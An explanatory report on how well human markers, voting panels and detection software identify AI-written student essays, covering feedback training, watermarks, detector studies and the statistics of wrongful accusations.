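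The score of 299 out of 300 is weaker evidence about student work than about magazine articles. Some people could recognise nearly all the typical magazine articles written by 2024 models, even when the text was meant to evade detection. But the human articles were written by professionals and checked by editors and proofreaders. A student's essay may be more formulaic, or contain second-language errors that none of these readers had to interpret, so their false positive rate on student essays could be quite different. The method is also slow. The readers judged 8 to 12 articles an hour, and at ten an hour a panel of five would need a combined 150 hours to judge 300 essays.

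*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on student writing. The study tested 19 researchers and students in language technology on texts in their native languages. Three of them judged 600 pairs of texts from a collection of Chinese student essays. Either text in a pair could be human or AI, so the judges could not simply pick the more machine-like one. They were right 96%, 96% and 99% of the time.

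Across all 16 collections, in nine languages, the 19 judges averaged 87.6%. Some scores were much lower, including 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Only one person judged each of those two collections, so the low scores could be due to either the texts or the judge. Most of the other tests used pairs of one human and one AI text, which are easier to judge than single essays. Still, the results for the Chinese essays are good evidence that skilled judges can tell student writing from AI text, at least when the models are from about 2024 and nobody has edited their output.

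### Why five judges can beat one

A majority vote helps because one judge's mistake does no harm if at least three of the others are right. Suppose each of five judges has a probability *p* of being right about an essay, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, and there are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four. So the probability that the majority is right is

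10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For judges who are right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%.

| One judge | Majority of five, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting helps most when the judges are already good, and it doesn't help when they are guessing. The experienced teachers tested by Fleckenstein and colleagues were right 55% of the time on single essays, and by this calculation a vote among five of them would be right only 59% of the time.

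Now suppose the five judges share a false belief, such as that students never write formally, and it misleads all of them on 20 of 100 essays. To be right about 70 essays overall, each judge must be right about 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. The majority will be right about roughly 79 of those 80, so its overall accuracy is 79%, compared with 84% if all the judges' errors were independent. Adding judges would barely help, because no panel with that belief can exceed 80%, whereas eleven judges with independent errors would reach 92%. If the judges were all wrong about the same 30 essays, the vote would be no more accurate than one judge.

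When judges share a mistaken belief, their errors also fall on the same students each time. A panel that believes formal prose comes from a machine will wrongly accuse students who write formally, and may well do so unanimously. Judges should therefore reach their verdicts separately, then check whether their reasons differed.

The five experts' errors seem to have been nearly independent. On average, each expert classified 90.7% of the 300 articles correctly. Five independent judges of that ability would make about two mistakes as a panel, and these five made one. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the experts looking for different things, such as stock vocabulary, invented names or unnatural quotations. Reader 3's false belief about slang did little damage because the others did not share it. The panel's one error came when three readers were looking for the same things.

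### Who is good at it?

Larger studies don't support extending the five experts' results to everyone who uses ChatGPT a lot. In the Czech experiment described below, how often people used language models did not predict their scores. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, asked 390 Japanese adults how often they used language models specifically for writing, and also found no clear effect. Waltzer and colleagues had earlier found that experience with ChatGPT made no clear difference among teachers.

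Zaitsu and colleagues, however, mention a 2024 essay contest in which a medical journal's editorial board struggled to recognise AI essays, but members who had used language models did better. The kind of use may matter more than the amount. Someone who edits AI text for a living has to read it closely and notice what needs changing, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes does not. One of the four inexperienced readers who judged the articles used AI every day, though not for writing, and did no better than the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the ten editors and writers with the right kind of experience also failed to qualify.

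General reasoning ability may help. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) found that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, strongly predicted how well people told AI text from human text. Empathy and executive functioning (skills such as controlling attention) did not predict it. Heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing.

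Age, gender and level of education made no difference in the Czech experiment. Participants who had studied computer science did better than some others when they received feedback, but there were only about ten of them. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), an experiment with news texts, found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, so familiarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy between people. Political orientation did not predict accuracy.

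None of these traits is a good enough guide for choosing markers. *Can novice teachers detect AI-generated texts in EFL writing?* (De Wilde, 2024) reports that even among new teachers of English, some were quite good at the task and others had more difficulty. The only convincing way to find out whether a marker can tell the difference is to test them on texts of known origin.

### Learning from immediate feedback

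Most markers never find out whether their suspicions were right, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested what happens when people are told whether they were right. They gave GPT-4o the openings of several hundred Czech texts from many genres and had it continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words of what the human author had written next.

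The 254 participants were native speakers, mostly students and graduates, with an average age of 24. Each saw 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts, said which text was easier to read and which they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to see the correct answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end.

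| Group | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every pair | 65.1% | 62.4% to 67.8% |
| No feedback until the end | 55.4% | 52.0% to 58.7% |

Only the feedback group improved during the session. In the researchers' statistical model, its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. If the rise was steady, the group went from just over half correct to about three quarters correct, so its average of 65.1% understates what people could do by the end. But the raw scores vary widely from trial to trial, so the three-quarters figure is only a rough estimate.

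Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were equally confident on average, at a little over 4 out of 7. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the top of the scale. With feedback, people who chose the top of the scale were right much more often. It is less certain that feedback improved calibration across the whole scale, since there was no statistically significant link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group.

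Participants made mistakes partly because they tended to assume, reasonably but wrongly, that the easier text to read was the human one. They found the AI text easier in about 70% of pairs. A few people who got no feedback were wrong most of the time. They had probably noticed a real difference between the texts but misread which kind was which, an error that a few corrections can fix. Feedback weakened the assumption about readability but did not remove it.

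A marker should not expect too much from 17 practice pairs. Even with feedback, the Czech participants scored lower than the untrained American teachers who got 70% of their pairs right, though the texts and languages were different. The participants were mostly young adults with no essays to mark, and the researchers tested them on text from one model in one sitting. The study doesn't show how much they would remember a month later, or how well they would judge a single essay rather than a pair.

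Other attempts at training have had mixed results. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which guidelines, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing only from chance to 55%. According to Milička and colleagues, only the training with examples had a statistically significant effect. They also note that Jakesch and colleagues found no improvement from immediate feedback with online profiles. The Czech participants may have learned more because they saw a labelled human text and a labelled AI text together after each answer, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

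Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026) argue in *Beyond Detection* that if people can learn to recognise AI writing, the skill should become a core competency for teachers and students. They cite the result of the five experts, but the researchers who tested them didn't train them or tell them which articles they had got wrong, so they are a poor example of training. De Wilde more modestly recommends that teacher training courses cover the subject.

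The 2026 training experiment closest to what teachers need used images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts 30 minutes of training. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they correctly recognised 14.2 percentage points more of the real images. Training that similarly reduced false alarms, where human work is mistaken for AI, would be especially valuable for markers, but spotting a badly drawn hand has little in common with judging an essay. A useful experiment for schools would train teachers on supervised work from their own courses, then test them weeks later on single essays and on output from a model they had not practised with.

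### Does the skill survive a new model?

The five experts faced one such change when OpenAI released o1-pro midway through the study. Four coped well, but the fifth, who had caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles. An employer could not have predicted that drop from the reader's earlier scores.

Ordinary readers may also have found OpenAI's reasoning models harder to recognise. The Japanese adults recognised GPT-4o's text 42.3% of the time and o1's 24.9% of the time, but they saw only one text from each model, so the difference may come from those particular texts. Zaitsu and colleagues used a seven-point scale and counted the neutral middle answer as wrong, so someone answering at random would score about 43%. The participants' overall score of 43.7% on AI texts was therefore no better than chance, but the 24.9% for o1 suggests that many people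 judged its text to be human rather than choosing the neutral answer.

Newer models have not made the task impossible for untrained people. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 43.0% of AI-altered posts and mistook about 22% of human posts for AI. That is a *d′* of about 0.6, similar to the teachers' results with much older models, even though these posts were AI-assisted and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote some of them. Telling that model not to sound like AI did not help its posts pass as human, as readers identified 52.6% of those written under that instruction.

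In *Can Humans Tell?*, people's accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements of a long session, but after about 30 it declined and they increasingly answered "fake". If markers tire in the same way, students whose work is marked late in a session are at greater risk of a false accusation than those whose work is marked early.

Testing markers regularly would help, but a short test is weak evidence that a marker is reliable. A marker who wrongly flags none of 30 honest essays could still flag nearly 10% of them in the long run. Reader 1 wrongly flagged none of the 60 human articles in the second and third sets, then 7 of the 30 in the last set. The human articles in that set were the same kind of journalism as before, but the AI articles were harder to recognise.

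## Does software now do better than people?

The best current software is far better than ordinary markers at identifying texts that a model wrote in full and nobody edited. In tests that Desai and colleagues published in November 2026, two programs each caught 97% of such texts, and together they wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Results were weaker when a model had reworded a person's ideas. Some other programs are much less accurate, so whether software does better than people also depends on the program.

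### How detectors work

Some detectors score how predictable a text is, since language models tend to choose likely words. The detector runs the finished essay through a model of its own and looks up the probability of each word the writer chose. It then combines these into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, *p*₂ that of the second, and *n* is the number of words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20; at 1 in 100, it would be 100. A low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the answer, but a student who writes in stock phrases also gets a low figure.

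A detector can use a different model from the one that wrote the essay. Hao measured perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019, because most newer models don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate it.

The most common detectors are classifiers, which learn from essays of known origin. In some, developers choose what the program measures, such as perplexity or sentence length, and the program learns how to weigh the measurements. In others, developers adjust an existing language model until its output separates the human essays from the AI ones. Hao reports that these adjusted models usually score slightly higher, but that their classifications are harder to explain and their accuracy may fall sharply on unfamiliar kinds of essay.

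Hao describes another option for tests with a few fixed questions. A program compares each candidate's essay with a pool of perhaps 200 AI essays on the same question and looks for overlapping passages. This can sometimes catch an essay that mixes human and AI writing, but it is impractical when teachers keep setting new questions.

A marker can also ask a general-purpose chatbot whether AI wrote an answer. In March 2026, Hao called this highly unreliable, which was true of older models. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o (2024) was right about who wrote the words 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. Critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* in May 2026 for asking Claude whether a prize contender had used AI, but Desai and colleagues think the magazine was only a few months too early.

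Accuracy still depends heavily on which chatbot is used. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to classify research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 46.7% of them as AI-written.

### Watermarks

A company can also plant a signal, called a watermark, in its model's text. In one common design, a secret key determines which half of the vocabulary is "green" before each new word, and the model slightly favours green words. Someone with the key can work out which words were green and count them. In 200 words written by a person, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in roughly one in a hundred million texts.

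Watermarks are becoming common because the EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking the text of Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic marks text worldwide, that the mark doesn't identify the customer, and that Google has built its own watermark into Gemini. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT text in the EU, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

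So far, markers can make little use of watermarks. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) notes that most people cannot test for Claude's mark, because the companies keep their detectors and keys under tight control. OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken its watermark. *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) points out that a missing watermark doesn't clear a student either, because the text may have come from an unmarked model. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a model produced the wording, but not that the student broke a rule.

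### Thirty-six thousand documents

Desai and colleagues pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, peer reviews and student essays. They gave each general model one document at a time, with no web search and no other samples of the writer's work. The model listed its evidence, with quotations, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the wording came from AI. They counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as a flag.

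| Software | Fully AI texts identified | Human ideas in AI wording, identified | English human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | Not scored | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

The figures for human ideas in AI wording are lower partly because AI wording in the collections includes even very light edits.

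The top programs have such low false positive rates that they are hard to rank. A program that flagged none of the 9,687 human texts could still have a long-run rate of up to about 0.03%, and one that flagged a single text could have a rate of up to about 0.05%. The researchers left out 2,002 other documents labelled human, including everything not in English, because they suspected that some contained machine translation or other automatic text. Even with those included, Carbon flagged only about 0.3% of the documents labelled human.

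The collections contain about 1,300 student essays written without AI, half of them by learners of English, so these low rates aren't based only on professional writing. But 1,300 essays are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.01%, since a program that wrongly flagged 1 in 500 might flag only two or three of them.

One of the paper's authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Pangram gave the researchers credits to use its software. These ties are a reason for others to repeat the test, which they can do because the collections are public. General models matched Pangram, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price, so the results don't obviously promote Pangram.

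Because these texts came from public collections, the programs may have been trained on them and their labels. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the programs on 200 stories dating from after their training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main test, so memory can't explain much of the result.

A university can't assume its own detector would do as well. The test did not include Turnitin's, one of the most widely used. Turnitin says it wrongly flags less than 1% of human-written documents (cited in Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*). Such claims are difficult to check because companies often rely on private data and methods (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*).

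### Why flags on recent texts are hard to interpret

Karr and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

Karr and colleagues call these later figures "flag rates" rather than false positive rates, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. Pangram's 50 flags could all be wrong, if every author wrote unaided, or all be right, if every flagged author pasted in a model's wording. The figures therefore don't show that the detectors have got worse. Pangram flagged about 20 more abstracts than GPTZero, so the two must have given different results for at least that many, and there is no way to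 tell which was right.

Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag three or four of the 336 recent abstracts, so most of its 50 flags would be correct. This assumes that people who write without AI still write as they did in 2015, which may not be true, since some have picked up words and habits from models.

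The share of recent abstracts flagged also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores, and suggest that the detectors treat some subjects unfairly. Unfair treatment can't fully explain the difference, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science. The abstracts in these fields changed, and more use of AI is the simplest explanation, though the data can't confirm it.

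Desai and colleagues had the same difficulty with news published after the models' release. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, about 50 times its rate in the main test. Either Carbon wrongly flagged a few human articles or Pangram missed a few written by AI. The same uncertainty has applied to student work since late 2022, so measuring the false positive rate accurately for today's students requires essays written under supervision.

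Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the recent abstracts that Gemini polished without seeing the article as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. The researchers present this as a risk to students who use AI only to improve their language. But the prompt asked for better prose rather than corrected grammar, so much of the wording may have been Gemini's. The researchers also found that rewriting tools sold to evade detection greatly reduce the share of AI text that detectors catch.

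### New models

A classifier learns what AI writing looks like from the models in its training set, but students may use a model that isn't in that set. Hao tested how much this matters with essays on two questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 400 essays. Hao trained a separate classifier on each model's essays, then tested it on essays by all seven.

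The classifiers were scored by area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Those trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini scored above 0.8, and often above 0.9, on essays from the others in that group. They generally did poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. Classifiers trained on either of those two worked on the other but not on the older models. So a detector could work well for two years and then stop working when students switched to a new version of the same product.

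Training one classifier on essays from all seven models solved the problem, and Hao recommends this approach. The result shows that developers can update a detector once they have examples from a new model, but not that the detector would work on a new model without those examples. The classifiers were also simple ones based on perplexity, and they were tested on only two essay questions.

A change in the kind of text can reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as a new AI model can. Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on two large collections and got good results within each, but accuracy dropped substantially on unfamiliar material. The features that mattered most also differed between the collections. One drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, while much of the human writing in the other was fiction, including books from Project Gutenberg, so a classifier trained on the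 second may partly have learned to recognise novels.

General models seem to cope better with text from new models. About 98% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which of the three biggest companies' models had written a text, even when those models were released after it. In July 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022, and on AI imitations of the same authors. The detectors rarely flagged the human passages but sometimes missed the imitations.

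### What a score does to a marker's judgement

In practice, a marker usually sees the software's score and then decides what to do. They can be more accurate than both the software and their own unaided judgement only by overruling the software mainly when it is wrong. To do this, they need some sense of when their own judgement is good, which most teachers in the earlier experiments lacked.

The evidence from real marking can't show which of these happens. In the test by Perkins and colleagues, markers mostly reported the submissions that Turnitin had given high scores, but they might have suspected the same ones without it. In a 2024 survey covered by Education Week (2024), 79% of teenagers whose teachers had wrongly flagged their work said it had also gone through a detector, but that doesn't show whether the teachers suspected them before seeing the detector's result.

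The closest experiment concerns grades rather than authorship. Researchers gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece student work with deliberately wrong scores and told them that either an AI or another teacher had graded it. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from AI, which widened the gap in fairness by 22%. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the study tested the usual reassurance about AI, "don't worry, a human will check its work".

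An accusation of cheating is also a harsh verdict, so the result is worrying for markers who use detectors. But every teacher in the experiment saw a score, so it shows the effect of the AI label, not of seeing a score. Teachers may also feel more confident about correcting a grade than about contradicting software on who wrote an essay. A direct test would have markers judge essays, then let them revise their judgements after seeing a detector's scores, some of which would be wrong. If they followed the wrong scores as often as the right ones, they would be relying on the software instead of their own judgement.

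The order in which a marker judges an answer and sees the software's score probably matters. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back an AI's decision until the end, so that it doesn't anchor the person's own. A marker could write down any concerns about an answer, such as a reference that doesn't exist, before looking at the software's score, so that the notes are separate evidence.

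It may also help to show markers evidence instead of a verdict. Pudasaini and colleagues mention GLTR, an early tool that showed how predictable each word was and improved people's ability to spot machine text. General models can also explain their verdicts in sentences, but a convincing explanation may not be the real reason for a verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before language models existed. When it argued this about texts with human ideas in AI wording, it judged the wording correctly only 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% overall. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts barely changed. A marker reading such an explanation should check the evidence it quotes, not just whether the argument sounds right.

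### Which comparisons hold

The case for software is strongest when the alternative is an untrained marker reading a complete AI-written essay in English. In the earlier experiments, the five groups of teachers and lecturers who judged single texts wrongly flagged between 21% and 46% of human work. Carbon's false positive rate on coursework would be only about 1% even if it were a hundred times higher than in the main test. By the earlier calculation, a marker as good as the teachers who judged pairs would catch about 6% of AI-written essays if they wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. People and software judged different texts, but that could hardly explain the gap between 6% and the software's 97%.

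A panel of five expert readers, however, equalled the best detector in Russell and colleagues' early-2025 test on articles, the fairest comparison available. Current software has since scored about as well as that panel, and better than its average member, on a much wider range of texts. Only a test of both on the same new essays could show which is more accurate, although expert readers could not match software's ability to read a whole year group's coursework in an afternoon.

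These comparisons don't extend to short answers. The documents Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, and a 97% detection rate at that length is very weak evidence of the rate for 50-word exam answers.

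## How likely is it that a student called a cheat is innocent?

A judge who catches 97% of AI-written essays can still be wrong in most accusations, depending on how often the judge accuses honest students and what share of students are honest. On complete English texts, the best software of late 2026 flags so few human writers that nearly all its flags should be correct. If a lecturer had a typical score from the earlier experiments, most of the students they accused would be innocent.

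### From error rates to accusations

Call the base rate *b*, the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f*. In a pile of *N* answers, *bN* are AI-written, and the judge correctly flags *t* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are human-written, and the judge wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

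This is Bayes' rule applied to a yes-or-no verdict. One minus the result is the chance that an accused student is innocent, meaning that the answer is human-written.

The lecturers who judged excerpts resembling German theses caught 57% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 36% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were AI-written, they would correctly accuse 57 students and wrongly accuse 324, so about 15% of their accusations would be right. The five heavy users of AI caught 92.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human-written ones in the first set of newspaper and magazine articles that Russell and colleagues gave them. With the same mix of 1,000 answers, they would make about 93 correct accusations and 30 wrong ones, so 76% would be right. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts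 and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English human-written texts, which ranged from news and fiction to student essays. It would correctly flag 97 of the 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about one answer in every 11 such batches, so more than 99% of its flags would be right.

The next table gives the share of accused students who are innocent, at four base rates.

| Judge and texts | True and false positive rates | 1% AI-written | 10% | 30% | 50% |
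|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers, thesis excerpts | 57%, 36% | 98% | 85% | 60% | 39% |
| Expert readers, first set of articles | 92.7%, 3.3% | 78% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| Expert readers, last four sets | 85.5%, 6.2% | 88% | 39% | 14% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mixed English texts | 97%, 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The third row is a fairer guide to the expert readers, because the researchers had chosen them partly for doing well on the first set. The last row is based on a single wrong flag, and the true rate could be as high as 0.05%. If it were that high, about 5% of the students Carbon accused would be innocent at a base rate of 1%.

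Nobody knows the base rate in a particular class. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 12% of British undergraduates admitted putting AI text directly into assessed work, but a student who did so once may have written everything else unaided, and other students may have done it without admitting it. A base rate of 10% is therefore reasonable only as an illustration.

At a base rate of 10%, the odds that an answer is AI-written are 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*. That ratio is 1.6 for the lecturers, 28 for the expert readers on the first set and 9,700 for Carbon. The lecturers' accusations would become more reliable if they flagged fewer honest answers than if they caught more AI-written ones. If they caught every AI-written answer but still flagged 36% of honest ones, only 24% of their accusations would be right. If they caught 57% of AI-written answers,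 as they do now, but flagged only 1% of honest ones, 86% would be right.

A detector's percentage score also has to be adjusted for the base rate, the share of answers that are AI-written. Schnell imagines an instructor whose screen reads "98% AI-generated", and points out that this might be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Even if it is a probability, it assumes a base rate. Suppose the company calibrated its detector on a collection that was half AI-written. A score of 98% then means odds of 49 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the text itself multiplies the odds by 49. In a class where 10% of answers are AI-written, the probability that this one is AI-written is 84%. Where 1% are, it is 33%.

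### Forty honest essays

A false positive rate that looks small for one essay grows over a degree. If a judge wrongly flags a proportion *f* of honest essays, and the errors are independent, an honest student who hands in *n* essays has this chance of at least one flag:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 1%, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being wrongly accused at least once. The chance is 74% at the expert readers' rate of 3.3%, and 0.4% at Carbon's rate of 0.01%. In a year group of 1,000 honest students, about 330 would be wrongly accused at least once at the 1% rate, and about four at Carbon's rate.

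The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a student who writes unusually formal prose tends to do so in every essay. In the extreme case, the judge flags everything written by 1% of the students and nothing by the rest. The year group still gets 400 wrong flags, but they all fall on ten students, each accused 40 times. A misconduct panel might take a student's fourth flag as overwhelming evidence, but an honest student with an odd style would have the same record.

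### How far apart the two kinds of writing are

Total variation distance limits how low any judge can keep false accusations and missed AI-written work at the same time. An AI-written answer and a human-written one each have some chance of falling in a given set of possible texts. The distance is the largest difference between those two chances across all such sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that essays come in only three styles.

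| Style | Human-written essays | AI-written essays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed | 40% | 30% |
| Formal | 10% | 50% |

The set that separates the two sources best is the formal essays, where the difference is 50% minus 10%, so the distance is 0.4. Adding the mixed essays to the set would reduce the difference to 0.3. The texts that a judge would flag are themselves a set of this kind, whatever method the judge uses, which gives a limit on every judge:

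true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

According to Schnell, if half the texts are AI-written, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − distance) / 2, which is 30% in this example. A more skilled judge can't do better, because a formal essay by a student looks the same as one by a model.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues applied this standard statistical result to language models in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). A detector can catch 90% of AI-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the distance between AI and human text is at least 0.89. They argued that as models get better at imitating people, this distance will shrink and reliable detection will become harder. Their evidence came from an artificial toy language and from four sizes of the old model GPT-2, with the larger sizes producing text closer to human web text.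 To make the calculation possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards nearly everything a reader would notice about the wording.

The prediction has not come true so far for ordinary AI output. The same bound means the distance is at least the gap between any judge's two rates. Carbon's rates therefore put the distance between the AI-written and human-written texts in its test at about 0.97 or more. One likely reason for such a large distance is that companies train chatbots to give helpful answers rather than to write the way people typically do.

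Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments on deliberate disguise have held up better. They had a program paraphrase watermarked AI news passages up to five times. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the share of AI passages that the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. If 10% of students cheated and all of them used such a disguise, the share of accused students who are innocent would rise from 8% to 48%. Just as many honest students would be accused as before, but far fewer cheats would be caught.

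The same researchers showed that someone can cause a false positive on purpose. One type of detector stores everything a model writes and checks new texts for close matches. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which would put a near copy in the database. The detector would then flag the student's original. This method worked every time in the researchers' tests.

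### Does more text solve the problem?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that it applies to a judge with only one sample. If the distance is δ, there is some set of texts that AI writing falls into more often than human writing does, with a probability higher by δ. A judge with *n* samples from the same source can count how many fall in that set. The expected difference between an AI count and a human count is δ*n*, while the random variation in each count grows only in proportion to √*n*. With enough samples, the difference exceeds the random variation, however small δ is. The number of samples needed is roughly 1/δ² multiplied by a factor that depends on how much accuracy the judge wants. Before that factor is applied, the number is 100 for a distance of 0.1 and 10,000 for a distance of 0.01.

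They also tested this on old models. A simple classifier's area under the curve rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source together. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

The two papers don't contradict each other, and which one matters more depends on how much text the judge can collect. Chakraborty and colleagues were thinking of cases such as a suspicious Twitter account with hundreds of posts, whereas a marker usually has one essay. An essay contains many sentences, but those on the same topic depend on one another, so by the researchers' own formula the marker needs more of them. Several essays by the same student would help only if the student wrote all of them or AI did, and a student may have used AI for one essay out of eight. *Towards Possibilities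 & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of this debate, adds that in the worst case the essays of a whole class may closely follow the pattern of machine-written ones.

More text also won't correct every error. The argument compares AI writing with one known pattern of human writing, and an individual student may not fit that pattern. If a student always writes the way a model does, every further essay will add to the evidence against them.

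### Students who write like the model

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) presents a theory in which each student has their own pattern of writing, which the marker doesn't know, and some of these patterns may resemble AI output on the same task.

The main result takes three steps. Suppose a student's writing is within a distance δ of AI output. The bound applies to that student alone, so the detector's false positive rate for them must be at least *t* − δ. Now suppose a share *s* of all students are this close. The rate for everyone else can't be lower than zero, so averaging over all students gives

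average false positive rate ≥ *s* × (*t* − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI output, and the detector catches 80% of AI-written answers. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. If 10,000 honest students each handed in one essay, the detector would wrongly flag at least 750 on average.

Those errors fall unevenly across students, which the average doesn't show. If the other 90% of students are never wrongly flagged, any flag on one of them is correct. In the close group, the false positive rate is 75%, so at a base rate of 10% about 89% of flagged students would be innocent. A marker has no way of knowing which group a student belongs to, so the two flags would look identical.

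Garland also works out that if a university promises that no student will face a false positive rate above a chosen limit, the true positive rate can't exceed that limit plus the distance between AI output and the closest student's writing. With a limit of 1% and one student at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written work. The promise is very demanding because one student among thousands who writes much like AI is enough to make the detector nearly useless.

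### Are there many such students?

The mathematics is sound, but it only shows what follows if enough students write like the model. Nobody has measured *s* or δ for real students. Garland acknowledges this and explains that the example's numbers were chosen to give false positive rates similar to those earlier researchers had reported. The 7.5% is therefore not evidence that detectors make that many errors.

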